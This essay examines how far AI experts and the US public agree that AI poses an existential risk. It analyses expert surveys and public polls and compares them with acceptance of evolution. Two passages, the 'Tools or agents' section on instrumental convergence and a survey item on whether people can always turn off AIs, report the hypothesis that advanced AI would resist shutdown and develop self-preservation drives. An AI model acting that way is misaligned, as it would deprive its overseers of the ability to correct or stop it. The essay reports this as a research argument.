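| A much less accepting public | 61 to 65 percent accept it and 31 percent reject it | At most two-thirds affirm the danger, and most of the others reject it | Nearly everyone affirms it, or most of the others are unsure |
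| Experts assert the danger and the public doubts it | Scientists are 33 to 36 points ahead | Experts are at least 15 points ahead on the same question | The public is as worried as the experts, or more so |
| Division by religion and party | Religious people and Republicans reject it more often | The same groups doubt the danger more, by at least 10 points | The groups differ by only a few points, or the opposite groups doubt it |
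| Wider division among the better educated | The political and religious gaps grow with education | The gaps over AI risk are clearly wider among graduates | The gaps are the same size or narrower |

Each test has to specify which harm it covers, because near-universal agreement among experts that AI will put some people out of work wouldn't confirm a consensus about extinction. The type of answer also matters, because an average probability can hide deep disagreement. Even near-unanimity might mean less than it does for evolution. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubts that most people answering such surveys carefully analyse the risk.

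The second and third features don't always occur together. If 60 percent of the public and 40 percent of experts called a danger serious, much of the public would be unconvinced, as with evolution, but the experts would be even more doubtful. Only a like-for-like comparison of the two groups can show which one doubts more.

For the fourth feature, which groups doubt more matters as much as how large the gap is. NCSE reports that in Pew's 2009 survey, 57 percent of white evangelical Protestants and 49 percent of people who attended services at least weekly said that living things have always had their present form, compared with 31 percent of all adults. If people who doubt evolution also tend to doubt AI risk, these groups should be among the least worried about AI.

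Baum's work suggests that conservatives might doubt AI risk even if religion played no part. People who reject climate science are mainly those who dislike government regulation, according to *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, and warnings about AI also lead to calls for regulation. The same paper suggests motives for doubt with no obvious link to party, such as the belief that humans are in control of their tools.

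In his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman expects the opposite political division. He compares AI denial with climate denial, but says the deniers are now on the left, among liberals, journalists and academics. Much of the denial he describes is doubt about what AI can do, which leads people to dismiss its dangers as well. If he is right, opinion on AI risk divides by party, but people who reject evolution are probably more worried about AI than average.

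The fifth feature conflicts with the remedy Yampolskiy proposes. He thinks education is the only way to reduce denial, at least among AI researchers. But the political and religious divides over evolution were wider among better-educated Americans. If the public's views on AI risk followed the same pattern, teaching people more about AI might raise average concern but still leave the two sides further apart.

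Testing this requires a large survey, because it must compare the gap between two groups at different levels of education. Even if the survey finds no such divide over AI, one could still appear later, because political and religious groups may not have taken clear sides yet, as with GM food.

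## Do AI experts agree about the risk?

AI experts agree much less about existential risk than scientists do about evolution. Many give human extinction or a comparable disaster a small but real chance, others put the chance close to zero, and some think such a disaster is quite likely. They agree much more about everyday harms, such as the spread of false information, and about the need for safety research.

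### What AI researchers answered about extinction

The most quoted figure is a 5 percent chance of extinction. It comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published as a preprint in January 2024 and in a peer-reviewed journal in October 2025.

The October 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers, everyone who could be reached who had published in the past year in one of six leading AI conferences and journals. Each was offered $50 to take part, and 2,778 (15 percent) did. An "AI expert" in this survey is therefore someone who had recently published a paper on any AI topic. Few of them specialise in the dangers of AI, and only 10 percent said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest.

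Nearly all respondents answered two questions about the worst outcomes. For one, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist some day, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The other was one of three direct questions about extinction, assigned at random. Shortened versions of all four questions are in the table, with results in percent.

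| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5 | 38 |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5 | 47 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10 | 51 |
| AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5 | 41 |

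The median estimate was 10 percent for extinction through loss of control of AI and 5 percent for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so can't be more likely. The difference is smaller than it looks, because most people answer in round numbers. The median jumps from 5 to 10 percent as soon as more than half of a group answers at least 10 percent. Here, 51 percent did so for loss of control and 47 percent for AI in general, a difference that could be due to chance.

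### Why a median of 5 percent is not a consensus

A median forecast is the middle estimate in a group, and it gives no information about how far apart the other estimates are. Suppose that eleven researchers give these chances of extinction, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20, 50, 75

The median answer is 5 percent and the mean is 16 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports matching results for the survey's direct question without a time limit, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. But only two of the eleven researchers gave 5 percent. Two think there is no chance of extinction, and one thinks the chance is 75 percent. The median would have been the same if all eleven had answered 5 percent.

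The real answers also varied widely. Asked about long-run outcomes, 42 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent, 20 percent put it at 5 percent or more but below 10 percent, and 38 percent put it at 10 percent or more.

In a 2022 survey that Grace and colleagues cite, computational linguistics researchers answered a question more like Pew's on evolution, with two answers to choose from. They either agreed or disagreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 who took part, 36 percent agreed and 64 percent disagreed. Most disagreed even though someone who thinks such a catastrophe very unlikely could still call it plausible. The survey reached only about 5 percent of the researchers it was meant for, and it predates ChatGPT, so opinion in the field may have changed a lot since then.

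### Do the questions favour alarming answers?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific society for AI research, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In his view, just asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. He also objected to the instruction to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher expects. He said almost any result from such questions could support alarming conclusions.

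Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics point out that AI Impacts takes money from organisations that also support campaigns about existential risk.

Dietterich's point about assuming high-level machine intelligence doesn't explain the results, because none of the three direct questions about extinction told respondents to assume it, and their medians were the same or higher. His broader point has some support. The mean was 9 percent when "extremely bad" was one of five outcomes that had to add up to 100 percent, but 16.2 percent when respondents considered extinction or disempowerment alone. The median was 5 percent both times, so asking about the disaster by itself probably raises the higher estimates.

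Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered her critics in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She says people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. She argues that this is worth checking, because it would be a good reason for the public to relax if it were true. She also notes that all four wordings produced similar medians, and says that half of the respondents considered everyday risks before any question mentioned extinction. To critics who say that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of such events, she replies that every AI policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that well-informed people's guesses are better than unstated ones.

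This is a good answer to the claim that no one in the field is worried, but a weaker defence of the number itself. In another study, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace replies that a person who means one in a million would enter 0 or 1 percent, not 5. She adds that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave estimates that were similar to the others' or somewhat higher. Both points make it unlikely that AI researchers were off by a factor of a million, but the researchers might still give quite different numbers if asked differently.

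Dietterich's refusal also raises the possibility that sceptics stayed away, leaving a more worried group of respondents. AI Impacts estimates that about 15 percent of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome less than a 5 percent chance, the share giving it 5 percent or more would fall from 58 to about 49 percent. The median would fall only slightly, to just under 5 percent.

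Nobody knows what the many researchers who never opened the survey think. But the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so few can have ignored it because of their views on extinction. The median estimate was also 5 percent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to the estimates.

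Grace acknowledges that the 5 percent covers more than extinction, a weakness that matters more for headlines. "Severe disempowerment" could mean that people survive without control over their future, and some respondents wrote in harms other than extinction. She thinks there is some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the figure.

The answers are also three years old. In 2023 the respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems, but OpenAI released a collection of AI results in mathematics in October 2026. Respondents who expected much slower progress might judge the danger differently now. Grace ran a fourth edition of the survey in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon". They had still not appeared in March 2026, according to Manifold's *The probability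 of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), a betting question that depends on them.

### Few researchers name extinction as their greatest worry

A larger survey seems to suggest the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their biggest worry. The team, at University College London (UCL), invited 99,516 people in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. It counted anyone who had recently put an AI-related paper in a large online archive as an AI researcher. This definition is broader than the one AI Impacts used, because it includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it.

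The UCL researchers asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They chose not to ask for probabilities, which they think hide the diversity and uncertainty of researchers' views. They sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. The most common categories were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1), while existential risk came to 3.4 percent.

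O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets. It shows that existential risk isn't what most researchers worry about first, but it doesn't show that they dismiss it, and it is compatible with what AI Impacts found. If 60 out of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 5 percent or more, but 57 of those 60 worry more about fraud or false information because these harms are already happening, only 3 would name extinction. Similarly, 93 percent of the UCL respondents did not name jobs, but that doesn't mean they expect AI to have no effect on jobs.

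The 3 percent also depends on how the coders defined the categories. They put worries about keeping AI under human control or aligned with human values in a separate category, which had 4.0 percent of answers. Three other categories, for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment, add 4.6 percent. Even if all of these answers were about existential risk and none was counted twice, the total would be 12 percent. Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

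The two teams also disagree about which survey represents the field better. AI Impacts puts UCL's response rate at 4 percent, while O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent. Both figures are right, because the higher one counts the 7,595 surveys that people started and the lower one matches the 4,260 that UCL analysed. Both rates are well below the 15 percent for AI Impacts, and UCL offered no payment. People with strong feelings about AI may therefore be more common among UCL's respondents, though it's hard to say whether this would raise or lower the 3 percent.

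### Who counts as an expert changes the answer

People who work on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, before a summit on the subject, 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25 percent and their mean was 34 percent. Nine of them put it at 70 percent or more.

The summit result is not directly comparable with the 5 percent from AI Impacts, because the summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war. Selection is a more serious problem, as with any survey of safety researchers, because the organisers invited people who worked on existential risk. Even within this group, estimates ran from 5 to 95 percent.

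Similarly, individual researchers' public estimates tend to be high because those who think the chance is negligible have less reason to announce a number. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman 2026) lists three such estimates. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

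For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field asked 111 experts of different kinds how far they agreed with the same statements. Field emailed about 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10 percent responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship programme on AI safety. The table gives average agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

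| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers' averages differ widely from those of the other two groups, which are close to each other. The exact gaps mean little, because the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests the group had only seven people. Still, the direction of the difference fits the high estimates at the summit.

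Acceptance of evolution, by contrast, was nearly the same however narrowly Pew defined a scientist. AI experts therefore fail the test of near-unanimity on existential risk in both ways. In some surveys, far more than a quarter of them doubt the danger, and the size of the risk they report depends on which experts answer.

### Tools or agents

Field found that beliefs about AI tended to fall into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people will be able to switch them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Other experts see advanced AI as an agent that could become uncontrollable. They expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and they want developers to be more careful.

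The second view draws on "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same subgoals. An AI that runs a factory and an AI that searches for a cure would both fail if someone switched them off, so each would have a reason to prevent that, even if nobody had programmed it to value survival.

The abstract of Field's paper says that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of this concept, but that figure is too low. In the detailed results, 21 percent is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the rest knew a little about it. About half of all respondents still expected advanced AI to develop self-preservation drives, so many accepted the conclusion without knowing the term.

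The link between familiarity with safety concepts and concern looks strong in some of Field's results. Among people who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than humans), 15 percent thought we can always just turn off an AI, compared with 41 percent of the others. But familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. That accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, so most of the disagreement must have other sources.

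Field also asked respondents for their views before and after they read a short passage, either a warning about AI or, for comparison, an ordinary news article. Views moved slightly towards concern, but too little to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study might do, but the result suggests that experts aren't sceptical merely because they have never come across the argument.

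Researchers also disagree about whether AGI will arrive at all. In the UCL survey, 51 percent agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and the rest took neither side. Among those who thought it inevitable, about 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2 percent named hype. Among those who didn't, the figures were 1 percent and 10 percent.

### Catastrophe forecasts depend on the speed of progress

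The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. The surveys separate the danger of advanced AI from the question of how soon it will arrive. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the panel began with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. Many hold senior positions at leading universities, companies and think tanks. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public.

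The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, under two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, AI can by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The table gives the experts' median forecasts.

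| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In these forecasts, rapid progress makes a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. Two experts could therefore agree on how dangerous each scenario is and still give very different overall estimates because only one expects rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of such a catastrophe this century to AI, compared with roughly 30 percent in the slow one.

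The 10 percent can't be compared directly with the 5 percent from AI Impacts. Humanity would survive most catastrophes that meet LEAP's threshold, so such catastrophes should be more likely than extinction. But the AI Impacts question also includes a permanent loss of control in which nobody dies, and it has no end date.

The panel's experts disagree a lot about how AI will develop. The quarter with the highest forecasts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, while the lowest quarter expected 10 percent or less. The experts' fields explain little of this disagreement. In the first three waves, the institute made 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, such as economists and computer scientists, on questions about AI progress. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

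Experts sound far more alarmed when the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 international experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. MIT Sloan describes the group as a mix of AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The experts judged that if AI development continues as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030.

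That is at least ten times the 1 percent that LEAP's experts gave for 2030 even with rapid progress. But Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, while LEAP's threshold is over 800 million deaths at today's population. LEAP's experts gave a 62 percent chance by 2050 to a smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Much of the apparent contradiction therefore comes from the studies' different definitions of catastrophe.

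### What most experts agree on

Experts agree most about harms that people can already see. In the AI Impacts survey, 86 percent of respondents said AI making false information easy to spread deserves substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figure was 79 percent for manipulation of public opinion. It was 73 percent both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These majorities are large, but smaller than the near-unanimous one on evolution.

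Most researchers are also optimistic about AI overall. In the UCL survey, 87 percent said AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9 percent said the risks are greater. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent of respondents thought good long-run outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Support for safety research is broad and has grown. The share of researchers who told AI Impacts that society should give it a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 70 percent in 2023. In Field's survey, only 17 percent said that safety work often slows progress and wastes time, and 77 percent (rounded to 78 in the abstract) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth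 of the experts must have agreed with both statements about these risks. The two views are consistent if they see safety work as a kind of insurance.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists among LEAP's forecasters agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

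Researchers agreed less about slowing AI down than about safety research. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 percent chose a slower rate, 27 percent the current rate and 39 percent a faster one. More than half also thought people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

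## How worried is the public about AI, and along what lines does it divide?

Most Americans are worried about AI, and for several years Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried. In September 2026, two polls found Democrats far more worried than Republicans, so a partisan gap like the one on evolution may be starting to form. Young adults are the most negative age group, while people with and without a college degree see about the same amount of risk.

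### What the polls found in 2026

More Americans expect AI to harm society than to help it. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 40 percent of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected a positive one. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) repeats a question about AI in daily life that Pew has asked every year since 2021. Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports views on human survival. The table gives the main results as percentages of US adults.

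| Poll | Fieldwork in 2026 | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | 17–23 February, 5,119 adults | Effect of AI on society over the next 20 years | 40 negative, 16 positive, 31 equally both, 13 not sure |
| Pew | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults | Feelings about the increased use of AI in daily life | 52 more concerned than excited, 9 more excited than concerned, 37 both equally |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults | Pace of AI development | 64 too fast, 27 about right, 8 too slow |
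| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Threat to human survival from future AI | 38 very concerned, 35 somewhat concerned, 25 not so concerned or not concerned at all |

In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, but only 53 percent thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. So at least a fifth of adults were concerned about human survival but did not expect AI to do net harm in their own daily lives. When asked which danger concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose AI agents doing so on their own.

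*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, to check whether results like these depend on one pollster's methods. All five used random samples. Roser left out polls of opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. One such poll found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3 percent.

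Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, by margins that depended on the answer choices. Pew and Gallup offered a middle option, and only 9 percent chose the positive answer. Quinnipiac offered no middle option when it asked in March whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34 percent said more good while 55 percent said more harm. In the Ipsos survey, only 2 percent called AI an extremely good thing for society, compared with 17 percent who called it an extremely bad one.

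Almost all of the rise in public concern about AI came in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The share of adults who told Pew they were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021, 38 percent in 2022 and 52 percent in 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since then, through three more years of rapid progress. Concern also didn't fall as the share of adults who use chatbots rose from a third in 2024 to about half in 2026.

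Another survey series does show a recent rise in negative views of AI. According to Semafor, nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Gallup (2026) describes this as a reversal after two years of improving attitudes and finds it especially large among young adults.

Americans rank near the top internationally for pessimism about AI, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. It reports that 35 percent of Americans see AI's present impact on society as negative and 10 percent as positive, while most of the rest call it mixed. A 2026 Gallup poll of 37 countries found that positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in 34 of them, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*. Fear tended to be highest in wealthy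 countries with many daily users, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", according to Gault (2026) in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*.

### Concern, probability and priority

Far more people agree that AI could endanger humanity than think it probably will, and very few rank AI above other problems. Headlines about public "worry" mix up these three views.

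Quinnipiac's 73 percent comes from the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who thinks the chance is one in a hundred can reasonably answer "somewhat concerned", because the outcome would be so bad and the question is only about what "could potentially" happen.

In a YouGov poll, 46 percent of people were concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, pointed out that "concerned" could mean that people thought this was probable, thought it would be terrible, or felt anxious about it. It therefore asked about anxiety and probability separately in its own poll of 2,444 adults in April 2023. In that poll, 72 percent said they worried little or not at all in daily life about the negative effects of AI. Only 9 percent thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction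 within 10 years, and 22 percent within 50 years.

The news site The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27 percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

These two groups hardly overlap. The 25 percent in the title are the voters who thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two issues, and only about 2 percent of voters did both. About 7 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely therefore put AI in their top two, compared with about 5 percent of other voters. These shares come from rounded figures, but voters who thought AI would probably destroy humanity were barely more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

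But people can care about AI without naming it as one of their top two issues. Someone with high rent and a sick parent, for example, may care about AI and still put housing and health care first. When AP-NORC asked about the government's aims for AI without making people choose between them, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control. Some of the 27 percent may have given an answer they had never thought about before and would not act on.

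AI also ranked low among threats to humanity, at least in 2023. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 42 percent chose nuclear war, 8 percent a pandemic and 4 percent AI.

Whether the public accepts the danger of AI as widely as it accepts evolution depends on how acceptance is measured. About two-thirds of adults accepted evolution in Pew's 2014 survey, and nearly all the others rejected it. A slightly larger share is at least somewhat concerned about AI's threat to human survival, but only about a quarter of voters think extinction is likely.

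### How wording changes the answers

The most extreme example of a wording effect comes from an experiment with college graduates, attached to a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. When the question asked for a percentage, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI was 5 percent, or 1 in 20. When the question first showed the odds of rare events and asked for an answer in odds, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

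The second version changed both the examples and the answer format, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. Either could have a large effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, a person who thinks extinction very unlikely will tend to write 1 or 5, because smaller numbers look odd there. After reading that a familiar accident has odds of about one in a million, the same person has reason to consider odds that small. Most people have probably never settled on a probability of human extinction, so they base their answer on the examples and format in the question. A public median estimate of extinction risk is therefore nearly worthless on its own, though comparisons between groups that answered the same version can still be useful.

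Smaller changes in wording can also reverse a result. In January 2023, Monmouth University asked Americans about "computers that can think for themselves", and 9 percent expected AI to do more good than harm, while 41 percent expected more harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description and offered more answers. It estimated that 48 percent expected more good and 31 percent more harm. It wasn't certain why the polls differed so much, but thought Monmouth's phrase might make people picture a hostile machine.

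Support for halting AI development depends on the options a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found just under two-thirds of adults in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove their systems safe. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, only 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Many supporters of a pause would probably prefer a slowdown if the poll offered one. A poll described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

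Offering a "not sure" option can also change a poll's results. In a poll of 9–11 May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 69 percent of independents thought AI was moving too fast. In another poll three weeks later, YouGov (2026) found 59 percent. The drop probably reflects the answer options rather than a change of opinion. In the first poll, all respondents answered too fast, about right or too slow. In the second, about a fifth of independents answered neither too fast nor about right. Almost nobody in that poll answered too slow, so most of that fifth must have been unsure. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that about a fifth of the public say they are not sure on some AI questions when Pew gives them that option.

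More people are unsure about AI than about evolution. When Pew asked about evolution in 2014, only 4 percent of adults said they didn't know or gave no answer. Loosely held opinions are easier for events, arguments or politicians to change.

### Can an hour of argument change people's minds?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a small test of this. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the dangers of superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone. He gave a 13-minute talk, followed by a 35-minute conversation in which the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments, and then audience questions.

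About 180 people came to the event, and 89 filled in the same short survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded, choosing from seven ranges such as 20–40 percent. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent before the event to 60–80 percent afterwards. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people chose the same range both times, while 29 chose a higher one afterwards and 6 chose a lower one.

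People who had heard less about the subject before were more likely to move up. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

All of these groups gave similar estimates beforehand, and the event raised the newcomers' estimates above the experts', so the newcomers weren't catching up with better-informed people. The simplest explanation is that newcomers heard most of the arguments for the first time, while the experts already knew them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better at judging the counterarguments.

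The 20 percent of self-described experts who lowered their estimates were only two people, which could easily be chance. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its starting estimates were far above those of AI researchers. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the change lasted beyond that evening. Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the study, had an interest in the result.

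Even so, the result fits poorly with evidence from teaching evolution, where more knowledge barely changed the views of people whose identity was at stake. It also differs from Field's experiment on AI experts, in which a short warning had no clear effect. Newcomers to the AI debate seem open to persuasion, perhaps because few yet see an opinion on AI as a sign of which group they belong to.

The same study mentions two polls on whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2023, 70 percent of a national sample of 1,001 voters said it should, but in 2024 about 40 percent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The students may have been more sceptical because they were well educated, because they used AI more or for some reason particular to Harvard, but one campus survey isn't enough to tell which.

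### Age, sex and education

The fullest set of comparisons between groups comes from *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison report published in June 2026. Its survey, which ran from 7 to 16 October 2025, asked 2,519 adults how risky AI will be for society. The table shows the percentage of each group who chose one of the two highest risk levels on a five-point scale.

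| Group | High risk for society |
|---|---|
| All adults | 48.6 |
| Democrats | 48.7 |
| Independents | 49.5 |
| Republicans | 47.0 |
| High school or less | 48.3 |
| Some college | 49.2 |
| Four-year degree or more | 48.1 |
| Aged 18–25 | 57.4 |
| Aged 26–35 | 52.7 |
| Aged 36–64 | 47.3 |
| Aged 65 and over | 44.1 |
| Men | 45.1 |
| Women | 51.0 |

Age made the largest difference, at 13 points between the youngest and oldest adults. The parties were less than 2 points apart, and so were the three levels of education.

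Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI's future impact* (2026) reports a similar age pattern in February 2026. Among adults under 30, 48 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent of those aged 65 and over. Nearly equal shares of the two groups expected a positive effect (14 percent of the younger and 15 percent of the older), but the older group was much more likely to be unsure (21 percent against 8). Part of the age gap is therefore a difference in how many people have an opinion.

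Young people are more worried than older people in some polls but not in all. In YouGov's poll at the end of May, 28 percent of adults under 45 said AI was advancing at about the right pace, compared with 18 percent of older adults. AP-NORC found the reverse in September, when people under 30 were more likely than those over 60 to call development too fast. Some of this difference may come from people in their thirties and early forties, whom YouGov counts in its younger group and AP-NORC does not. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that older people were less likely to think AI could cause human extinction.

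Women are somewhat more worried than men, by 6 points in the Wisconsin survey. Fox News found in December 2025 that women were also more likely to favour careful development over a race with countries like China. In Rethink Priorities' poll, women were more doubtful than men that AI would ever become more intelligent than people, but more supportive of a pause. This counts against the idea that people dismiss the danger mainly because they doubt AI will become very capable.

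Public opinion on AI differs most clearly from opinion on evolution in how it varies with education. Acceptance of evolution rises with education, but people at every level of education gave nearly the same answers about AI's risk to society. They differed more on its benefits. In the Wisconsin survey, 28 percent of graduates and 21 percent of people with a high school education or less rated the benefits for society highly. Graduates were also more likely to support industry funding for AI research, by 61 to 39 percent.

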